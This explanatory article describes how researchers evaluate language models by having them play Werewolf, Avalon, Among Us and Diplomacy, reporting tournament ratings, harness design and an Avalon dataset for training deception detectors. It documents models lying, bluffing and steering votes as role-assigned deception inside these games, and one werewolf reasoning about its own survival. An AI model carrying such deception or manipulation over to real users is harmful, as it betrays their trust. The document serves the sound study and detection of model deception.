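# Social Deduction and Negotiation Games as Tests of Language Models

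## What are these games, and why are language models tested on them?

In a social deduction game, some players hold secret roles and the others must work out who they are through talk and votes. Well-known examples are Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us. Diplomacy, a board game of war and negotiation, is closely related, but its players hide their plans instead of their roles. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play all four games, and have published the results as evidence of how well a model can persuade, deceive, reason about other players and cooperate.

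### The rules of the four games

Werewolf, also called Mafia, has many versions. A common one for language models has eight players: two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, and two villagers with special powers, the Seer and the Doctor. At the start only the werewolves know who their teammates are. The game alternates between night and day. At night the werewolves agree on a victim, the Doctor picks one player to protect, and the Seer picks one player and learns that player's role. The victim dies unless the Doctor chose to protect them. In the morning a moderator announces who died, if anyone did, and the survivors debate openly and vote on whom to exile. The village wins once it has exiled both werewolves, and the werewolves win as soon as they equal the other survivors in number. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) and *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues,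 2026) both use this line-up, with small differences in the voting and in what the Doctor may do.

A Seer who names a werewolf in the debate gives the villagers the information they most need, but becomes the obvious target for the next night. A werewolf can also claim to be the Seer, so the villagers have reason to doubt the real one. In simulations by Bailis and colleagues, the villagers won 1.2% of 100,000 games when the players exchanged no information, and every game when the Seer announced each werewolf found and the villagers always believed it. The simulated players followed very crude rules, and the 1.2% is probably partly due to *Werewolf Arena* requiring a majority vote for an exile, which players who cannot talk will seldom reach. The villagers' win rate in real games falls somewhere between the two figures, depending on what people say and who believes them.

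Avalon (in full, The Resistance: Avalon) replaces killing with sabotage. Good players outnumber evil ones, but the evil players know each other. One good player, Merlin, also knows who the evil players are. The game lasts at most five quests. For each quest, a leader proposes a team, and all players vote publicly on whether to send it. The members of an approved team then choose anonymously to pass or fail the quest, and one fail is usually enough for the quest to fail. After four rejected teams in a row, the fifth goes without a vote, so neither side can stall forever. Evil wins if three quests fail. If three succeed, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is. Evil wins if the guess is right, and good wins if it is wrong.

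Merlin therefore has to steer the others without seeming to know too much, and the ordinary good players, called Servants, benefit from acting as though they had secret knowledge. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which one player interpreted the earlier votes so accurately, and named the culprits so firmly, that the Assassin correctly guessed that player was Merlin. The six-player variant in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023) adds two roles: Morgana, who is evil, and Percival, a good player who sees Merlin and Morgana but cannot tell which is which.

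In the video game Among Us, most players are crewmates, who move around a map and complete small tasks, while a minority are impostors, who try to kill crewmates without being seen. When somebody reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, everyone stops to discuss and vote on whom to eject. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) adapts the game to text for language models, with five crewmates and two impostors. An impostor may kill, pretend to do a task, or escape through a vent. The crew wins by finishing all tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win by outnumbering the crew or by lasting until a limit of 50 steps. In another version, *Lies We Can See* (2026), there are six crewmates, the impostors need only equal the crew in number, the default limit is 200 steps, and dead crewmates go on doing tasks as ghosts. Changes like these affect each side's odds of winning,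 so a win rate from one version does not apply to another.

Diplomacy has no fixed sides. Seven players each command one of the Great Powers of Europe in 1901: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first power to own 18 of them wins. Russia starts with four units and everyone else with three. Each turn, the players first negotiate, by private message or by announcement to all, and then write secret orders that all take effect at once. Players may exchange free-text messages in full-press Diplomacy but send none in no-press Diplomacy.

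In Diplomacy, a unit can hold its place, move, support another unit's hold or move, or (if it is a fleet) carry an army across the sea. Combat uses no dice. Each unit has a strength of one, each valid support adds one, and the stronger side wins, so a single army cannot dislodge a single defender. A power that wants to grow usually needs a neighbour's support, but no rule stops the neighbour from promising support and then ordering something else. *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 project by the online publisher Every, used these rules and allowed each model up to five messages in a negotiation phase.

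In Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, a small team whose members know each other, called the informed minority, plays against a larger team that lacks this knowledge but can outvote them. A werewolf who openly admits its role loses the next vote, so the minority has to deceive. The majority mostly has to detect deception, although the Seer and Merlin also have to hide their roles. In Diplomacy, everybody sees the whole board, and the secrets are players' intentions and private conversations. Two players may be allies one year and enemies the next, and only one can win outright. The rules allow every player to lie but don't require anyone to. This affects what a lie shows about a model, because lying is part of the werewolf's role, whereas a model that breaks its word as France has chosen one of several ways to play.

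### Before 2025

Programs were playing Werewolf years before chatbots were. The AIWolf contests began in 2014, with one division in a simplified artificial language and another in ordinary Japanese or English. Most entrants to the natural-language division in 2023 built on ChatGPT. In *AIWolfDial 2023*, the organisers, Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), still doubted that these agents inferred roles by logic, and expected that it would be hard to make one keep up a lie. Also in 2023, Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, had GPT-3.5 play all seven seats of a Werewolf game, and O'Gara wrote *Hoodwinked*, a murder mystery in a locked house with one impostor. Light and colleagues tried ChatGPT on the good side of Avalon against simple rule-based bots. It won 22.2% of games, while another rule-based bot in its place won 38.2%. In 2024 Chi and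 colleagues released *AMONGAGENTS*, the first text version of Among Us in this line of work, with a map of 14 rooms, and Bailis and colleagues ran a small Werewolf tournament between Google's and OpenAI's models. The models in these studies are several generations old and their scores are no guide to current systems, but later evaluators reused the set-ups with few changes. Nearly all of these environments remain text-only, according to the survey of earlier work in *QUACK* (2026).

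### One turn, as a model meets it

A language model receives and returns text, and software called a harness connects it to the game. The harness shows the model the state of the game, asks it for an action, checks the answer and handles errors. The Werewolf harness of Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where models compete at games, is a good example of how a turn works. Suppose the model is the Seer on the second day.

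The game program logs every event and labels each entry with who may see it. The Seer's copy contains the public debate, the votes, the deaths and the results of its own two investigations, but not the werewolves' choices at night. The harness then builds a prompt containing the rules, the model's role, the list of living players, the player's copy of the log in chronological order with the model's own earlier reasoning, and a task, such as writing a message to the group or voting. The prompt also instructs the model to play for its team's victory rather than its own survival, since a villager's sacrifice may help its team win.

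The model answers in two fields. One holds its reasoning, which no other player sees and which the researchers keep for analysis. The other holds its action, such as a chat message, a vote or the name of a player to investigate. The harness then extracts the action in a form the game program can use, tolerating minor formatting errors. If it cannot read the answer, it prompts the model again. If the log has grown too long for the model, the harness cuts the oldest quarter and retries. After a set number of failures, the model forfeits the turn, which the rules of Werewolf always permit, and the game continues.

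Other harnesses work differently. Light and colleagues used a second language model to parse the players' replies, turning a sentence like "I would like to choose players 1, 3, and 4" into a list of numbers. They also had each player rewrite a running summary, because a five-player game can produce 5,000 words of conversation, more than the models of 2023 could take in. Bailis and colleagues let the players bid for the right to speak, from 0 (happy to listen) to 4 (someone has addressed me directly), whereas in Game Arena the players speak in turn, at most twice a day.

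A model playing Diplomacy needs more support because it has to understand a map. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness that lists every legal move and, for each unit, the adjacent territories, the nearest enemies and the shortest paths to them. A model that fails to answer within 30 seconds or gives an invalid order gets another try, and if that fails too, its unit holds. Even so, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders. Rewriting the prompt to push for attack raised one small model's wins as France from three in ten games to nine in ten. Ten games is a small sample, but a jump of that size with no change to the model means that scores depend on the harness as well as the model.

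Evaluators also choose the other players. In self-play, copies of one model fill every seat. In cross-play, different models play together, and a model's player pool is the set of models it plays with and against when it is rated. The AIWolf organisers already distinguished the two, using "self-match" games as preliminaries and "mutual-match" games as finals. Self-play cannot rank models, since every seat holds the same one, but it can show whether a set of rules favours one side, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used it to tune their Werewolf rules. In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise self-play as a way to study social skill, objecting that most Werewolf studies rely on it, get formulaic talk as a result, and score that talk with coarse measures such as how long a player survived.

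### Why evaluators use games

Researchers turn to these games largely because they are dissatisfied with ordinary tests. A typical benchmark is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. It stops distinguishing between strong models once they answer nearly all the questions correctly, and the questions may leak into the training data of later models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues cite both problems. They also consider the usual alternative, in which people or another language model judge which of two answers is better, inconsistent and prone to favour long or flattering answers. A game needs no such judge because the program running it determines the winner.

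Games also get harder as the players improve. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso expect Among Us to outlast most benchmarks because a multiplayer game sets no limit on how cunning the players can become. This is plausible, but a rating earned against opponents is relative to those opponents, and it may rise because they are weaker. Memorisation may also still help in games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues claim that games defeat it, but in their own chess matches the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the team added a variant with prescribed openings. Free conversation among eight players is much harder to memorise than a chess opening, but it may also have stock lines of argument.

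Golechha and Garriga-Alonso criticize earlier tests of deception for asking a model for one false statement or offering it a choice between two options. In their game, they give the models only the rules, with no examples or suggestions of how to deceive, and impostors work out their own ways of misleading the crew. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also relies on the opposed incentives that come with the roles in Among Us. Every wanted to know whether models built to be faithful assistants would keep their word when they were competing. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that Werewolf is useful to safety researchers because it makes a model both produce and resist manipulation in a setting where nobody gets hurt.

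The objective result of a game depends on every player, but evaluators want to measure one model. A villager can reason perfectly and lose because three other villagers voted for the wrong player, and a werewolf can play badly and win because the Seer died on the first night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that raw win rates in Werewolf mix a player's skill with the luck of the role, and they list the fair division of credit within a team as an open question. The other players can also change their behaviour when an experimenter changes one of them. Xu and colleagues gave the village side lessons from past games and left the werewolves as they were, intending them as a fixed baseline, but found that the werewolves' behaviour changed too. Duffy and colleagues kept everything else fixed by having the model under test always play France, against six copies of the same small model, for 20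 games. This makes the scores comparable with one another, but they measure only how well each model plays France against that opponent.

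## How have models done in Werewolf tournaments?

Between 2024 and 2026, Google Research, the French start-up Foaster, and Kaggle with Google DeepMind each ranked language models by having them play Werewolf against each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro won Google Research's tournament, GPT-5 won Foaster's, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads Kaggle's. In Google Research's and Foaster's games, one model played the whole village side and another played both werewolves, so each result is for a team of copies of one model. Kaggle mixed eight models at random in each game and ran about 150 times as many games as Foaster.

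### Werewolf Arena (2024)

Bailis and colleagues at Google Research wanted to test when a model chooses to speak as well as what it says, so before each turn in the debate, every living player bids from 0 to 4 and the highest bidder speaks. The program breaks ties at random, with better odds for anyone the previous speaker mentioned. After eight turns, the players vote. At the end of the round, each player summarizes the debate for its own use in the next round.

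Most players bid 0 at the start of a debate, when they had little to go on, and more wanted to speak as it went on. Among players whom the previous speaker had mentioned, around 40% of bids were 4 throughout the debate. In one game the Seer exposed a werewolf, and both werewolves bid 4 to defend the exposed one while the other players bid 0 or 2.

Bailis and colleagues also held a mock vote after every line of debate, which did not affect the game and which the players did not remember. On average, a majority had settled on one target between the second and fifth lines, so the early speeches had the most influence. Players could still change their minds after that. In one debate, the Seer accused a werewolf called Derek, and the village split at once because some players suspected the Seer instead. Derek invented a role for himself and accused another player. The Doctor kept doubting the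 Seer until another player supported the Seer and pointed out how oddly Derek was behaving.

Six models took part, three from Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash) and three from OpenAI (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5). At first, models played only against others from the same company. Each pair played ten games, with each model playing the villagers in five and the werewolves in five, and each model also played five games against itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the other Gemini models both as villagers and as werewolves, and GPT-4 finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 then played a ten-game final. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better, mostly because of its results as the villagers.

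Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that ten games are too few to settle much. Their check that the rules were fair also used too few games. In self-play, villagers won two or three of five games (40% to 60%) with every model except GPT-3.5. But even if the rules let villagers win 70% of the time, they would still win two or three games out of five about 44% of the time.

GPT-4 may have lost partly because its style made its werewolves easy to identify. In the logs, they spoke 3.13 times per round on average, against 1.75 for Gemini's, and they wrote long, formal messages that hinted at doubts about other players and appealed to consensus. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote shorter messages, used sarcasm and showed frustration. The Gemini villagers found the GPT-4 style suspicious. Long-windedness may make a bad disguise, but six players at the table wrote like Gemini and two like GPT-4, so the villagers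 could also have found the werewolves by noticing this difference, without any deduction about the game. Bailis and colleagues observed that both models seemed able to identify the other team by its style, and thought that GPT-4's werewolves made this easier by talking so much.

They also measured when each model's Seers revealed what they knew and whether the village believed them, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to find every role reveal by a Seer in the logs. GPT-4's Seers waited longest, making their first reveal in round 2.00 on average (counting from zero), compared with 0.67 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.00 for GPT-3.5. When GPT-4o's Seer exposed a werewolf, the village exiled that werewolf 90.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4, 54.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20% for GPT-3.5 and zero for Gemini Flash. Nearly a quarter of GPT-3.5's reveals ended with the village exiling the Seer.

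Bailis and colleagues credit the two GPT-4 models' success to good timing. Their results make this doubtful, since the older Gemini Pro revealed itself as the Seer almost immediately (round 0.11) and the village believed it 75% of the time, more often than it believed GPT-4. The listeners were also copies of the speaker, so a high rate of belief may mean that a model argues well as the Seer or that it is easily convinced as a villager.

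### Foaster (2025)

Foaster, which builds AI agents for businesses, ran a tournament of seven models. Every pair played ten games, for 210 in all, so each model played 60, half as the werewolves and half as the village. The AI news site The Decoder also reports 210 games, although its description of ten games per role would make 420.

The games have six players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers. The Witch has two single-use potions. One saves the werewolves' victim, who may be the Witch herself, and the other kills a player of her choice. In each of the three rounds of daytime debate, a player may speak once or pass. Speakers first declare whether their speech is a defence, an attack or an analysis. Defences come first, then attacks, then analyses.

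Foaster's main addition to the game is an elected mayor. Before the first night, any player may run and make a short speech. All the players then vote and give a reason, with a runoff if there is a tie. The mayor breaks ties in the daytime votes and names a successor if eliminated. Foaster introduced the election because players otherwise have almost nothing to discuss on the first day, and the speeches and votes give them a record to argue over.

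The mayor has a lot of power in a game this small. If the werewolves kill somebody on the first night, five players remain, and two of them are werewolves. If one of those two is also the mayor, the pair can exile anyone they choose unless all three villagers vote for the same player. When the villagers split their votes, the werewolves' target either gets the most votes or ties for the most, and the mayor breaks the tie.

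Foaster rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which the winner of a game takes points from the loser, and more if the loser had the higher rating. Each model has one rating as werewolf and another as villager, and its overall rating is the average of the two.

| Model | Overall Elo | Elo as werewolf | Elo as villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1492 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1261 | 1163 | 1360 |
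| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1188 | 1103 | 1273 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 1176 | 1077 | 1274 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1173 | 1107 | 1239 |
| Kimi K2 | 1130 | 1168 | 1091 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 980 | 931 | 1030 |

GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games (96.7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro won 63.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.7%. GPT-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, came last with 15%. The gap between GPT-5 and the rest is too wide for luck to explain, but luck could explain the order of the three models in the middle of the table. They are within 15 Elo points of each other, and each pair played only ten games.

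Five of the seven models have a higher rating as villagers than as werewolves. This probably has more to do with the rules than with the models, since villager ratings average roughly 100 points higher, as one would expect if the village won most of the games. Kimi K2 did better as a werewolf despite this gap. Foaster has since added Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and a newer Kimi K2. Grok 4 Fast is the best werewolf of the three, with a rating of 1242, but it is still far behind GPT-5.

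#### How the models played

Foaster recorded the private reasoning that each model wrote alongside each public message, so it can compare what a player told the village with what the player was planning. This assumes that the written reasoning reflects what produced the move.

As a werewolf, GPT-5 almost always ran for mayor on a promise of order, with equal speaking time, reasons for each vote and a tie-break rule announced beforehand. Once elected, it accused players who fell short of these standards. In one game, the Seer campaigned on decisiveness but then kept quiet, as a sensible Seer often does. The two GPT-5 werewolves called this hypocrisy, and the village exiled the Seer on the first day. In another game, the werewolves spent the first night planning the next day's conversation. They killed Oscar, who had stood for mayor, because they expected suspicion to fall on the other candidates,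 Bob and Jules. They agreed to let those two accuse each other, and the next day Bob did turn on Jules.

Other models' werewolves often gave themselves away. One played by Gemini 2.5 Pro told the village whom the Witch had saved, which only the Witch and the werewolves could know, and a GPT-5 villager noticed immediately. Kimi K2 made the same mistake and then claimed to be the Witch to explain it. The lie worked for a while, until the real Witch used her poison to expose it. Two GPT-oss werewolves defended themselves in almost identical words, and a villager pointed out that they seemed to be reading from one script. Having copies of one model play both werewolves probably contributed to that last mistake, since the copies had the same habits, but it may also have helped stronger pairs coordinate.

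Villagers made mistakes that are harder to understand. In one game with four players left, a werewolf thanked the Witch, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, for saving him during the night. Flash had saved someone else, but it publicly confirmed his story and concluded from it that an innocent player was a werewolf, and the village lost. Several models also voted out their own Seer because the Seer's accusation seemed rude or premature, or because it lacked "receipts", the players' word for quotations and votes that anybody could check.

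Foaster also measured what it calls manipulation success, the share of days on which the village exiled one of its own while the model was playing the werewolves. GPT-5 scored about 93% on both the first and second days. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60% to 44% and Kimi K2 from 53% to 30%. According to The Decoder, Foaster's explanation is that lies become harder to maintain as information accumulates.

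This measure shows less than its name suggests. If the werewolves kill one player on the first night and the village then exiles one of the five survivors at random, it will exile a villager 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-day score therefore matches chance, and the models below it did worse than chance, presumably because the villagers had worked out something about who the werewolves were. Only GPT-5 shows a clear sign of steering the vote.

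Foaster's descriptions of each model's style are even weaker evidence. Foaster gives excerpts from selected games and calls them representative, but does not count how often each behaviour occurred. Its one-line description of Grok 4 as a werewolf is identical to its description of GPT-5 mini, so it doesn't distinguish the two models, whether they play the same way or somebody copied the text.

The same caution applies to Foaster's claim that social skill improves in steps as models get larger. Foaster sorts campaigns for mayor into five levels, starting with incoherent votes and speeches. At a slightly higher level, both werewolves run and split their support, while better players have only one run. Larger open models reached the higher levels more often than smaller ones. Foaster also found OpenAI's o3 disciplined and its smaller o4-mini rigid, even though both are reasoning models, which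 write out a chain of thought before they answer. But the o3 and o4-mini games came from earlier tests outside the tournament, and companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds for those models.

### Kaggle Game Arena (2026)

Kaggle opened its Werewolf leaderboard on 2 February 2026. Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places, in an evaluation dated 22 January. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published a technical report in September on 31,472 games between eight models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

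The program deals the eight roles at random, and one model may hold several seats, including both werewolves. With eight models for eight seats, each model filled about 31,500 seats on average, nearly 4,000 of them as the Seer. By comparison, Foaster's figures for GPT-5 as a werewolf come from 30 games.

Mixed seating solves some of the problems with the earlier tournaments. A villager can no longer find the werewolves by looking for the two players with an unfamiliar style, because the table may have five or six styles. A Seer also has to convince other models, which may judge arguments differently than it does. However, a model's result now depends heavily on its assigned teammates, and only a very large number of games can average that out.

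The rules also differ from Foaster's. There is no mayor, a tied vote exiles nobody, and everyone learns a player's role when that player dies. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adjusted these rules until the villagers won 56.7% of games with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in every seat.

In Foaster's games, werewolves often voted against their own partner. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so regularly once the village had turned on its partner, with private reasoning about both its own survival and the werewolves' chances later on. An outsider cannot easily tell whether such a vote is good strategy or self-preservation, and a model that has not been told its goal might reasonably try to stay alive. Game Arena explicitly tells models to play for the team, so a vote that saves the player but hurts the team counts as a mistake there.

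#### The ratings

Kaggle ranks the models by an equilibrium rating instead of their average results. The rating is based on differences between models' win rates in the same role, and it measures each model against a game-theoretic equilibrium of the whole player pool. A model rated 0% breaks even against the equilibrium mix of opponents and roles. A model with a negative rating does worse than that mix, but doesn't necessarily lose most of its games.

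| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01% to 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% |
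| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview is first, and its interval is just above Gemini 3 Flash Preview's, with no overlap. The intervals of Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap, so their order is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is fifth, separated from the models above and below it. The bottom three are the two Grok models, which are practically level, and GPT-5 mini, whose interval overlaps with both of theirs. Three other ranking methods, including Elo, give the same order for all eight models when applied to the same games.

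The number of games matters for that agreement. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 games and looked for cycles, in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The samples averaged about two cycles each, and the full set had none. A thousand games is almost five times as many as Foaster played, although Foaster's simpler seating makes each game more informative about the two models in it.

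The winner of Foaster's tournament does not appear in Kaggle's table, but GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, came third there. GPT-5 mini finished in the middle of Foaster's table and last in Kaggle's. These results are compatible because the opponents in Kaggle's tournament were different and mostly newer.

#### Strengths by role

The rating also splits into contributions from each of the four roles. GPT-5 mini does badly in all four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning have negative contributions as the Seer, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues take as a sign that these models struggle to pass on private information without attracting suspicion. This is plausible and fits the trouble that the weaker Seers had in 2024. But the figure depends only on whether the Seer's team won, so a Seer that investigates the wrong players, or behaves so conspicuously that the werewolves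 kill it on the second night, would produce the same result.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe the two Gemini models as making balanced, positive contributions in every role. But Gemini 3 Flash Preview has a negative overall rating, so the description cannot be quite right for that model if its role contributions add up to its overall rating.

The team also measured how replacing one model with another affects a group of players with the same role. For every combination of models that had filled, say, the four villager seats, they compared the win rates before and after the swap, then averaged the differences. Swapping in Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the average result in every role, whichever model it replaced. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 were improvements on everything except Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models were generally weak teammates, and the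 Claude models' results varied by role. A ranking based on whole-team results could in principle reward a model that wins at its partners' expense, but there is no sign in this analysis that Gemini 3 Pro Preview does so.

#### Cost and the other games

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared each model's rating with its average cost per game. No rival achieved a higher rating than three of the models at the same cost or less. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning was the cheapest of the three, Gemini 3 Flash Preview played far better for slightly more, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview played best. For each of the other five, including GPT-5 mini, a stronger model cost the same or less. Cost matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, because each game requires eight players to read a growing transcript many times. Foaster found even its smaller games expensive.

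Google had a stake in the outcome. Google DeepMind, Kaggle and Google Cloud built Game Arena, and Google's models took the first two places. A Google model had also won Google Research's tournament in 2024. Tuning the rules on games that Gemini 3 Pro Preview played against itself may also have helped that model slightly. There is no sign of a general bias towards Google, though. In Game Arena's heads-up poker tournament, GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini 3 Pro Preview came eighth out of ten, losing money overall. Grok 4, which is seventh in Werewolf, came third in poker. Kaggle has also published the game logs, so outsiders can recompute the ratings.

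#### Models without a result

Eleven models appear in the technical report, but o3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 have no Werewolf rating. The eight rated models are all from February 2026 or earlier. None of the three tournaments includes the newest models from the big companies, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the published rankings don't show which model plays Werewolf best today.

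The most recent contest of this kind used Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which every player has a special power and the good team wins by executing a particular evil player, the Demon. Patel (2026), a podcast host, had models play many matches for *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. He reports that the evil players devised elaborate schemes together and improvised bluffs, and that the good players often worked out who the conspirators were. He also saw limits in how the models planned and reasoned over a long game. Foaster described similar planning by GPT-5 a year earlier, but GPT-5 was the only model it tested that could do this reliably.

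## What do Avalon and Among Us test that Werewolf does not?

Werewolf players learn nearly everything from talk and votes. According to Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, the game is a natural test of social skill partly because it is "language-only". Avalon and Among Us give players more sources of information. In Avalon, Merlin has to use a secret without giving it away, and in Among Us, a witness may be able to contradict what somebody says in a meeting.

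### Merlin's problem

Merlin in Avalon takes a bigger risk than the Seer in Werewolf. The village can still use what the Seer revealed before dying, whereas the good side loses if the Assassin identifies Merlin, even after three successful quests. If the good side completes three quests with probability q, and the Assassin then identifies Merlin with probability a, the good side wins with probability q × (1 − a). Merlin's hints raise q, but they also raise a, and plainer hints raise a more.

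Light and colleagues ran 1,000 five-player games between simple rule-based bots as a baseline. The good bots completed three quests in 57.3% of games. The Assassin bot then chose at random among the three good players and found Merlin a third of the time, so the good side won 38.2% of all games. A bolder Merlin who led the good side to three quests in every game would still win less often than the good bots if the Assassin identified Merlin more than 61.8% of the time.

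Merlin's public votes are also a risk, because the Assassin may notice a player who rejects every team with an evil member. The Merlin bot votes this way, which is safe only because the Assassin bot ignores votes.

Light and colleagues then put GPT-3.5 in the Assassin's seat, and later in all five seats.

| Players | Games | Evil won by failing three quests | Evil won by naming Merlin | Good won |
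|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots in every seat | 1,000 | 42.7% | 19.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-3.5 as Assassin, no discussion | 30 | 20.0% | 6.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 as Assassin, with discussion | 30 | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 in every seat, with discussion | 60 | 48.3% | 35.0% | 16.7% |

As the Assassin, GPT-3.5 named Merlin twice in 30 silent games and 20 times in games with discussion. But the bots cannot talk, so GPT-3.5 also wrote their lines, with each bot's role in the prompt. Light and colleagues suspect that the lines written for Merlin gave the role away. The games with GPT-3.5 in every seat fit this explanation. Good completed three quests in 31 of the 60 games, and the Assassin found Merlin in 21 of those 31, or 68%. At that rate, even a good side that completed three quests in every game would win less often than the bots.

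The evil players also kept their secrets badly. One told the table that a proposed team was a good choice for Evil. An Assassin recommended a good player for a quest by praising that player's devotion to the evil cause. Light and colleagues treat these as mistakes because they had instructed players in the prompt to reveal their identity only rarely. But they had also instructed players not to pretend to be another role, and an evil player who obeyed could hardly pose as a good one.

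GPT-3.5 was better at deducing roles than at acting on its deductions. As a Servant with discussion, it correctly identified the side of 76.0% of players, slightly more than the rule-based Servant's 71.8%, yet it won far fewer games, so its win rate alone would not have shown how well it deduced roles. *Cooperation on the Fly* (2023) also compared games with and without discussion, and added GPT-4 and Llama 2, with 30 games in each setting.

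### Training a detector on Avalon

Researchers have since used Avalon to collect data on deception as well as to test models. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, assembled 250 games containing 5,000 utterances and trained a small model on them to find the evil players. They removed Merlin and the Assassin, so their version doesn't test whether Merlin can guide the good players without being identified. Each game has three good players and two evil ones. One good player, the Investigator, hears the other four speak after every quest and then names the suspects.

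The other four players make 4,000 of the utterances, each labelled with one of 37 tactics. Saad and colleagues arrange the tactics in a grid. One axis is how the speaker treats the truth, from openness through selective framing and carelessness to knowing falsehood. The other is the speaker's goal, which may be to cooperate, protect oneself, exploit a situation or harm someone else. Many of the evil players' tactics involve no false statement, such as "truthful misdirection", the hostile use of accurate information. Good players have labels too, including one for honest mistakes, because a detector that treats every error as a lie will wrongly flag good players as liars.

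Each of the Investigator's 1,000 utterances comes with a reasoning trace. For every other player, the trace gives the best explanation of their behaviour if they are good, the best explanation if they are evil, a level of suspicion from minimal to extreme, and what the Investigator thinks they believe. For strong suspects only, it adds what the player wants others to believe and why.

A program assigned the roles in these games, fixed the result of every quest in advance, and adjusted the votes so that every proposed team went ahead. No player was trying to win. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote dialogue to fit the assigned tactics, and a Claude model chose GPT-5.2's version in 84% to 96% of cases, depending on the round. GPT-5.4 wrote the traces. A detector trained on this material may partly learn how GPT-5.2 writes a liar's dialogue, which could differ from how a model lies when it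 is trying to win.

The traces themselves are accurate. By the last round, they identified both evil players in 233 of the 250 games, although the quest results alone were enough to do so in only 12. The judge that chose between two candidate traces knew the true roles, which could have inflated this figure. The effect was probably small, because two people who did not know the roles reviewed 79 of the pairs in which the judge had used them, and one agreed with its choice on 77 and the other on 78.

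Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 games and tested it on the other 25. Their best version, which learned to label tactics as well as write traces, named exactly the two evil players in 18 games. Claude Opus 5.5 also managed 18, GPT-5.6 Sol 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 12 with the same prompt. With only 25 test games, small differences in score mean little, and the trained model had the advantage of learning from games from the same source.

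A better test used 20 games between people, which had six players and kept Merlin and the Assassin. The same detector named exactly the right two players in 7 of them. The untrained model did so in 4 games with the same prompt and in 8 with a simpler prompt that did not ask for tactics. Round by round, every trained detector beat the untrained model on F1, a score that falls when a detector misses a culprit or accuses an innocent player, mostly because the trained detectors missed fewer culprits. It is unclear from so few games whether they also reach better final verdicts on human players.

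### Among Us: sightings as evidence

A text version of Among Us has to tell players what they would see on a screen. In a sample turn from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, the impostor's log lists three players leaving the Cafeteria, two for Upper Engine and one for Weapons. The impostor has walked to Medbay and taken a vent to Electrical, where it is alone. It decides to take another vent to Security, partly because its fake task there, fixing the wiring, would give it an alibi.

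If somebody reports a body soon afterwards, the impostor could claim to have been fixing the wiring in Security. That story is believable, but a crewmate who saw the impostor enter Medbay could ask how it crossed the ship so quickly. A kill is riskier because a third player in the room would know who did it and could call a meeting. Any player in Security can also check the cameras there.

In Werewolf, only players with special powers get information they can be sure of, whereas in Among Us any crewmate may happen to see evidence. This makes some lies riskier. But the logs are private, so the rest of the crew hears only the witness's account. An impostor can invent a sighting too, so the players still have to argue about whom to believe.

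*AMONGAGENTS* (Chi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, gave its players personalities. According to Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, it showed that GPT-4 could understand the game and play it well when the prompt encouraged deception and supplied examples. Their own sandbox does not give models this help.

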